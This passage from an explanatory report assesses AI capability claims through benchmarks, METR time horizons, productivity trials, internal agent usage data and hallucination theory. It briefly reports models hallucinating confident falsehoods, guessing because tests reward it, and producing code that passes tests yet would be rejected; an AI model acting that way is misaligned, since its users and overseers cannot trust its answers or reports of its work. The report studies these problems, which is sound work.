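In a second, more worrying experiment in the same paper, researchers changed the surface form of the questions, and the scores of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points overall and 19.8 in law and in ethics. Familiar phrasing had probably raised the original scores. But it would be a mistake to attribute the whole drop to memorization, because rewording a legal question can easily make it harder, and science and mathematics, where contamination was most common, did not show the largest drop.

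A benchmark can also become less informative even if its questions never leak into training data. Developers, even those acting in good faith, keep the methods that raise scores on popular benchmarks. Bean and colleagues point out that over the years these methods come to fit the benchmarks.

Bar exams also leave out abilities that examiners can take for granted because nearly every human candidate has them. Someone who can write a passable essay on contract law can almost certainly remember what a client said on Monday and notice that the client is upset. A model can pass without these abilities, and GPT-5, as noted earlier, scored zero for storing new memories. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) makes this point about the bar exam. Martínez adds that the exam is closed-book for people, while a model has absorbed so much legal text that it in effect takes the exam with the books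 open.

Finally, benchmark designers often choose what to test for convenience. In the review by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on questions that were already available. One example in the review is a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with people, and the rest can't support a claim that models are superhuman.

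The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish themselves. It isn't wholly negative, since Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, generally valid as a measure of school mathematics. The problem arises when people treat the score as a measure of "logical reasoning".

### Picking the real result

A pair of experiments shows that a model's win over experts can be hard to interpret. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. They asked 171 neuroscientists to pick the real abstract. They gave the same pairs to language models and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the models never had to explain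 or state an answer.

The models were right 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%, while random guessing would give 50%. Counting only the answers of people who rated themselves most expert in the topic raised the human score to 66.2%. The researchers also looked for signs that the models had memorized the papers and found none. Taken alone, this is good evidence for superhuman performance at predicting how an experiment will come out, a task that matters to scientists. The published literature seems to contain patterns that specialists don't use, or can't hold in mind all at once.

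Some of the same researchers then tried it with a far smaller network. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love trained a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. It did about as well as the human experts, though a network like that can't hold a sensible conversation or design an experiment.

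The second finding makes the first less impressive in one respect, because expert-level performance on this test evidently requires very little of what makes someone a neuroscientist. Matching or beating the experts is therefore no evidence that a model has their other skills. Much of an expert's feel for results may come from recognizing patterns in the literature, which a small network can also learn. The altered abstracts may also contain subtle oddities of wording that a language model detects and a reader doesn't. Either way, the larger models' 18-point lead over people is real, but only for choosing between two abstracts. Neuroscientists seldom have to do that, and they have to devise an experiment before there are any results to predict.

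### Tests built to resist models

As models mastered the older exams, researchers began writing new ones that models could not pass. The best known, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 closed-ended questions on subjects from rocket science to analytic philosophy. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote them, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, over 70,000 questions were submitted, and human reviewers saw only the roughly 13,000 that several leading models failed to answer correctly.

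Early scores were therefore guaranteed to be low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, and the best models in early 2025 got about 9%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's research agent, which could search the web, reached 26.6% in February of that year. Gemini 3 later got 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 55.5% on the *Humanity's Last Exam* page of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, and the top score on Scale Labs' own leaderboard in late November was 54.8%.

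Nobody knows exactly how much room models have left to improve, because some of the official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or unphysical answers. At that error rate, a physicist who answered every question correctly would score about 84%. FutureHouse, a research group that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper on the test, cites this estimate. The organizers now maintain a corrected version for when models reach the "noise ceiling" that wrong answers create.

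A score of 55% is already higher than any single person could get across so many fields. But it is still well below what the question writers should score in their own fields, which is the relevant comparison for whether a model can beat the best specialist at everything. Scale Labs also warns that even a high score would show expert-level performance only on closed-ended academic questions, not an ability to do research.

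The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles designed to need hardly any knowledge and to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) came out in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second. The designers treat scores under 5% as noise. For the second version, they kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved in trials.

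Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra 95.8% in November.

By then the designers had changed the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small interactive worlds with no instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal by experiment, and the score depends on how efficiently the player acts. At the launch in March, people could solve all the worlds, while leading models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

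Scores depend heavily on how the tester connects a model to the game. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. The 100% shows what an engineered system can do. For a claim about *all* tasks, 70% to 79% is the fairer measure, because nobody will adapt most tasks for a model, and people can play an unfamiliar game without anyone adapting it for them.

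| Test | Leading models at launch | Leading models later |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 9% (early 2025) | about 55% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | – | 100% (November 2026) |

### An exam of easy questions

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, measures the lowest level of performance instead of the highest. Kelly and colleagues started with silly mistakes by new models that people had posted on social media. They sorted these and similar examples into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, following a formatting rule or doing sums with money, and wrote new questions for each. One question shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

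A question qualified only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple, that it needed no special knowledge, and that a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd. The finished exam has 136 original questions, each with three close variants. Of the resulting 544 questions, 432 are private so that developers can't train on them.

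*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports how 18 models scored on families of four questions. To pass a family, a model must answer each question correctly on all four attempts, for a total of sixteen right answers. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and passed 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

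If Astra's mistakes were spread randomly across questions, it would have about a 70% chance (0.978^16) of getting sixteen answers in a row right. It did much better, so its mistakes must cluster on certain questions. Yet the top five models solved every family when they needed only one success in four attempts, so the remaining failures are mostly on questions that a model often answers correctly, but not reliably.

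Each original question stayed in the exam only if at least three of four human raters got it right, yet the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%. The exam therefore doesn't show that the best models are worse than ordinary people at easy questions, particularly as it uses questions that some model had already failed. A fair test of consistency would require the same sixteen answers from people, who also make mistakes when bored. The exam does show that models make mistakes that a careful person, given time to look again, would not. The best human at counting coffee mugs presumably scores 100%, which no model has matched.

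### Trouble with seeing

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects for 23%, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image, so the figures imply that models went wrong about twice as often on questions with images as on those without. Giving a model more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

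Other recent tests had similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive questions about pictures. In 53% of them the model had misperceived something visible, in 41% it had misjudged something the picture only implied, such as a hidden object or a person's motive, and in 5% its logic was faulty. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities. On 61.8% of its counting items, every model tested failed. GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 abilities but trailed a Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 Max, on colour perception.

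*How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, a paper by Ramachandran and colleagues for the ICLR conference of 2026, broke standard computer vision tasks, such as outlining objects and judging which surfaces are nearer, into steps that a chatbot could answer in words. The chatbots did respectably on all the tasks but fell far short of specialized vision programs on every one. They were better at naming what was in a picture than at judging its geometry. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now more than a year old, and some are two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The paper also compared them with other software, not people. Still, the weakness in spatial judgement matches the largest category of errors in November 2026.

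### Whether the failures run out

The record so far supports expecting models to score well on every test eventually. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months on the standard setup, and anyone who predicted that a particular benchmark would stay hard would usually have been wrong. The record also supports expecting that people will always be able to find new easy questions that models get wrong.

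Success on one test has been a poor guide to success on the next. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 only weeks before leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which people found no harder. This may be partly because developers train towards the current test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even carefully made fixed sets of puzzles can become vulnerable to this. If so, a high score shows that developers can fix a weakness once someone has pointed it out. A model that was superhuman at all tasks would also have to be free of the weaknesses that no one has pointed out.

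The second expectation is also flawed, because the failures come from people hunting for them. A determined search would turn up questions that fool humans too, as optical illusions do. The difficulty of finding a failure is therefore better evidence about the trend than the fact that one exists. In March 2026 failures were still easy to find. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of just 100 commonsense trick questions, contained three that all eight models tested got wrong on every run and ten that they always got right. The questions were never tried on a group of people. Google DeepMind is now running a contest, open until December 15, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. It would be useful to publish the number of attempts it takes to find each one. If that number rises steeply from year to year, the sceptics are running out of examples.

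Counting and spatial judgement look like the hardest known weaknesses to fix, because so many different models share them. But their answers can be checked, so a program can generate millions of practice pictures with, for example, a known number of objects in each. This kind of training isn't available for tasks without an answer key.

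## Coding and AI research: test suites, time horizons and records of use

If models beat specialists anywhere, coding is one of the first places to look, because programs can be checked automatically. A program runs or crashes, and programmers routinely write code to test whether it does what they intended. Much of AI research is programming too, but it also involves decisions, such as which idea to try next, that no test can grade immediately.

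### From short functions to whole repositories

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced an early coding test called HumanEval in 2021. It has 164 short exercises, such as writing a function that returns the largest number in a list, and automatic tests check each answer. GPT-3 solved none of them. Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on code, solved 28.8% on a single attempt, and by 2024 leading models solved more than 90%.

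Working programmers spend more of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 2,294 real bug reports and requests from twelve open-source projects. The model gets the report and the whole code base as it stood at the time, and its changes must pass the tests that came with the human fix. At first, the best model solved about 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that programmers had screened, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in November 2025. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores a few months later, after it audited problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in most of them. When Scale AI released a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, in September 2025, the top scores were about 23%.

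Models are already superhuman in at least one kind of contest. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best student team solved eleven.

Reinforcement learning explains much of this rise, and programming is one of the areas that developers explicitly targeted, as Epoch AI notes. Coding suits this training partly because results can be checked automatically. Public repositories also contain a huge number of past fixes, many with tests that fail before the change and pass after it, so developers can turn them into practice problems with little human labour. In addition, error messages give an agent a chance to notice mistakes and recover while it works.

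This training rewards code that passes the tests, but a colleague may want more than that. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers, asked by METR to review AI changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, would have rejected about half for poor code quality or for ignoring the project's conventions. The models did not get comments and a second try, as a human contributor normally would, so the rejections are better evidence that the test is too lenient than of what models could do with feedback.

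### How METR measures a time horizon

An employer can't tell from a score of 81% how much work to give a model. METR tries to express the same kind of result in hours of human work, using a measure it calls the time horizon.

The first step is to time people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original version, for which METR assembled 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a trading simulator thirty times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR's researchers had to estimate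 the length of 21 tasks.

Next, each AI agent attempts every task about eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve to the agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

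OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. With an 80% horizon about a fifth as long, β is about 0.86, which gives roughly this curve:

| Time a human needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 93% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours | 20% |

An agent with a two-hour horizon will finish some day-long tasks and fail some five-minute ones. The horizon is measured in the time a task takes a human, and the agent may run for far less. On the same curve, the agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates, so it doesn't report them, but a specialist's client may well expect that reliability.

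The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. METR read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. Only 2 of o1's 32 failures came from such repetition, though o1 gave up too early in half of the 32.

METR also examined whose working times should be used to measure task length. On a small set of jobs from its own code base, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a competent newcomer ten hours, and someone who knows the code perhaps one or two.

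### Longer tasks and wider error bars

By early 2026 the test was becoming too easy to measure the leading models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had more often guessed how long those would take humans. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that even its expanded task set, Time Horizon 1.1, was nearly saturated.

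METR replaced it in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow tenfold per year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the old doubling time of seven months.

Two recent checks suggest that the rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because doubling the length of every task would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the latest rate.

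Another correction accounts for human failures and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. In the original data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR used only the successes to set the times. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it did, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's times suggest, and the horizons have grown faster than measured.

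Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. METR assumes that difficulty rises as much between 3 and 30 minutes as between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose more or less as METR assumed. The time horizons of models that crossed this range therefore grew considerably with little real improvement. The leading models crossed it in 2023 and 2024, so the effect can't explain the fast growth in time horizons since then.

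Neither check addresses the more basic problem that METR's tasks may be unlike most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's desk work. METR rated its original tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved just as fast on those as on the tidy ones. That gives some support to the view that the trend will generalize, though a program could score even the messiest task. On freelance projects, length is a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed.

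### A trial with experienced developers

Comparing programmers' ordinary work with and without AI comes closer to measuring real use. METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, each taking about two hours, on large projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

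The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The models in the trial are long out of date, and the slowdown did not recur in a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to interpret. METR now considers this design unreliable and is looking for others.

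The first trial's finding that AI slowed programmers down is more dated than its finding that they misjudged the effect. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, yet they were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time, so later reports that rely on programmers' impressions need other evidence to support them.

### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published such data about its own researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at list prices, and the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people were comfortable running many agents, while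 most used them sparingly.

These numbers measure effort, and an agent can spend hours achieving nothing, so the success rates are more informative. To calculate them, OpenAI had an AI classifier review records of agent sessions, judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked, and estimate how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

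In November, a second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents succeeded without help 46% of the time on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Both kinds of work are highly technical, and inference code is fairly easy to check, so having an automatic check is evidently not enough for agents to succeed reliably.

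The rise from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret because researchers change what they delegate as they learn what agents can do. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones, and never improve. Their overall success rate would still double from 23% to 46% if routine tasks rose from 26% of delegated tasks in March to 72% in the autumn. Researchers could also delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. This seems more likely, since OpenAI's September post describes researchers delegating longer and more complex work over time, so the agents may have improved by more than the measured rise.

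There is also no human success rate to compare with the 46%. A researcher given an afternoon for each of the same tasks would fail at some of them, as METR's professionals did in about half their attempts at its longer tasks. The figures do show that people still have a large part in the work. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

### Hours on the benchmark, minutes at the office

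In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time on benchmarks and in real use. For the benchmark figure, he converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. For real use, he used OpenAI's November data and similar figures that Google released with its model Gemini 4 Argon.

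In his like-for-like comparison, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the leading models at the start of September, the benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of about 18 months, since 33 is about five doublings at METR's latest rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, forecasts based on the chart will be off by more each year, though the evidence of a widening gap so far covers only a few months.

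One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. The figure of 26.7 hours is converted from other test scores and is subject to the uncertainty of both scales, but an error in the conversion would have to be enormous to remove a 33-fold gap. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. That could weaken the ratio of 133, which compares the best models anywhere with OpenAI's internal record, but not the ratio of 33, which uses the same models on both sides. Naam has hardly any data on Anthropic and faults the company for not publishing it.

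The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask for something that can't be done, such as making a bad idea work. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which shortens the 80% horizon by another factor of five on the curve given earlier for o3. The 50% horizon would shrink by only about a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at all the others to have an 80% horizon at all.

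OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. On METR's original tasks, the 50% horizon was only four to six times the 80% horizon.

Familiarity with the code could explain much of the rest of the gap. METR times people who are new to the code, while a human estimate at OpenAI may reflect a colleague who knows the project. METR found that such people are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers. Combined with the factor of five from impossible tasks, this would produce a 25- to 90-fold gap even if the agent's ability were the same. Naam's ratios are therefore weaker evidence that the benchmark is wrong than they appear. They are still a reason for caution about what the benchmark measures, because a superhuman model would have to beat the specialist who already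 knows the project.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

A few engineers have used agents for jobs far beyond any of these horizons. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The code was that of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so the company is reporting on its own product.

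*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026), reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer also estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

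No human team could have moved Bun in 11 days, so these jobs are superhuman in speed. Agents can complete them despite a reliable horizon of 12 minutes because the old program already defines what the new one should do. They can translate it piece by piece, run both versions on the same inputs and try again wherever the results differ. A failure rate that would ruin a single long attempt then only adds time and expense. Similarly, voting at each step let agents finish a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi.

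A new product has no original to compare it against. Both accounts are also case reports, and engineers are less likely to write up a rewrite they abandoned. The accounts show that such work is possible with present models, but not how often it succeeds.

### Is AI research speeding up?

If agents make researchers much faster, AI progress should accelerate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. Anthropic could remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

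The main public finding is that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, measured on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the assessors think AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

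Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which AI does little to speed up, and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half, doubling total progress requires progress in methods to triple. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's assumptions give four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now, because the easier discoveries have already been made.

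Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12 times. But METR's trial showed that developers' impressions can be very unreliable, and Cotra's model squares any error in its inputs. If AI accounts for only part of the doubling, or if experiments can make up for labour more easily than the model assumes, the speed-up could be much lower. The doubling on the index is better evidence, though the index is biased towards checkable work.

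Even a tenfold speed-up would not mean that agents can do the whole job. A researcher could gain a lot from agents that are reliable only on short tasks by dividing a project into pieces, handing most of them to agents and catching the failures. As agents take on more of the work, researchers spend more of their day on the parts agents do badly. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and left the other 10% untouched, research would go ten times as fast, and researchers would spend all their time on the tasks that still need people.

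### Choosing what to try

Those remaining tasks probably include judging which ideas are worth pursuing. For METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR did find some progress in designing tests, rating models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

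*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published in August, tested a simpler judgement by having models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two models scored close to chance, and Astra scored below it.

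With 92 pairs, though, guessing gives a score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. The best result in August was therefore at the edge of what luck could produce, and the later scores don't necessarily mean that models got worse. But luck can't easily explain why none of them came near 77%.

In October, however, Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* (2026) that a model had beaten human experts at choosing experiments. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or person chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of the 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

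The tests differ in what a participant can learn along the way. In TasteVal, each experiment returns a result, so someone who starts with a poor idea can drop it and try another. This gives an advantage to a model that reads quickly and keeps track of every result. In TASTE, the model makes one choice and runs no experiments, so it has to predict how a proposal would turn out. Designing a useful test for METR is harder still, because the model must come up with the idea as well as judge it.

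TasteVal scores research by its results, while TASTE and METR's design task rely on expert opinion. If the experts share a mistaken preference, a model that avoids the mistake loses marks, the same limit that human raters impose in training. A low score on TASTE could therefore in principle mean that the model's taste is better than the experts'. Scores near chance make that unlikely, because a model with good taste should still agree with the experts on the easy pairs.

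Researchers could find out by carrying out both proposals in each pair and seeing which led to more. This would take months for every pair, and the same delay makes it hard to train a model to make such judgements by trial and error.

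## Hallucination and reliability: what the errors show

Models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, such as an invented date or court case, which researchers call hallucinations. Faulty code often produces an error message, but nothing warns the model or its reader about a hallucination, because it looks just like a true statement. A superhuman model therefore has to be reliable as well as knowledgeable. A doctor who knew more medicine than anyone alive would not be the best doctor if they occasionally made up a dose and stated it as confidently as a correct one.

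*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. In May 2025, the researchers asked it for the birthday of their lead author, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

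Models repeat some falsehoods because people wrote them on the web. But Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model trained only to predict text would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true. Their example is a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People write such things all the time, so a good predictor has to treat sentences of this kind as likely. If the model generates one, the sentence will almost certainly be false, since no general rule determines who ate what.

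The proof assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because correcting probabilities that are systematically too high or too low reduces the loss.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once, perhaps in an obituary. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data won't include that person's birthday. Roughly the same odds apply to the next statement somebody writes, so about 20% of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. The method behind this estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates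 the data well will make about 20% of its own birthday statements about such people, and it can only guess their dates. It will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so about 19.9% of all its birthday statements will be false.

In general,

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − small corrections.

For the 100 million birthdays, the corrections in the 2025 paper lower the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 18%. Facts that appear many times don't add to this minimum. Einstein's birthday is one example, and models seldom get it wrong.

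The 2025 paper derives this minimum from a broader claim, that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so we can turn it into a judge that accepts a statement if its probability is above a cutoff. The researchers imagine testing this judge on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. They prove that

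share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − miscalibration.

If a birthday is missing from the training data, nothing in the data distinguishes the true date from the other 364, so the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the judge's cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong on the half of the test made up of true dates. The formula then gives 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a blind guess at a birthday is wrong.

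The formula also covers other kinds of error, some of which a better model can avoid. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Counting letters is hard for models because they process text as tokens, which often contain several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and found the single D. Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or to invent references to publications, since most publications appear in the data more than once. Models have made both kinds of error, but better training or a database could remove the causes.

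The guaranteed minimum rate of hallucination applies to a base model, which has only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, but makes it somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala expect that even a superintelligent model would hallucinate if it were trained only to predict text. This is an obstacle to the strictest version of the claim, in which nearly all of a model's ability comes from pretraining, but not to the looser versions.

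### A wrong guess costs nothing on most tests

Even if later training can remove hallucinations, many remain. Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question where a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores on average 10 points more than one that always answers "I don't know".

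Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses a point. The same guess now earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 points on average, so declining is better. Even a penalty of one-ninth of a point would cancel the gain from guessing. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*, the penalty should be t / (1 − t) points, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

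| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
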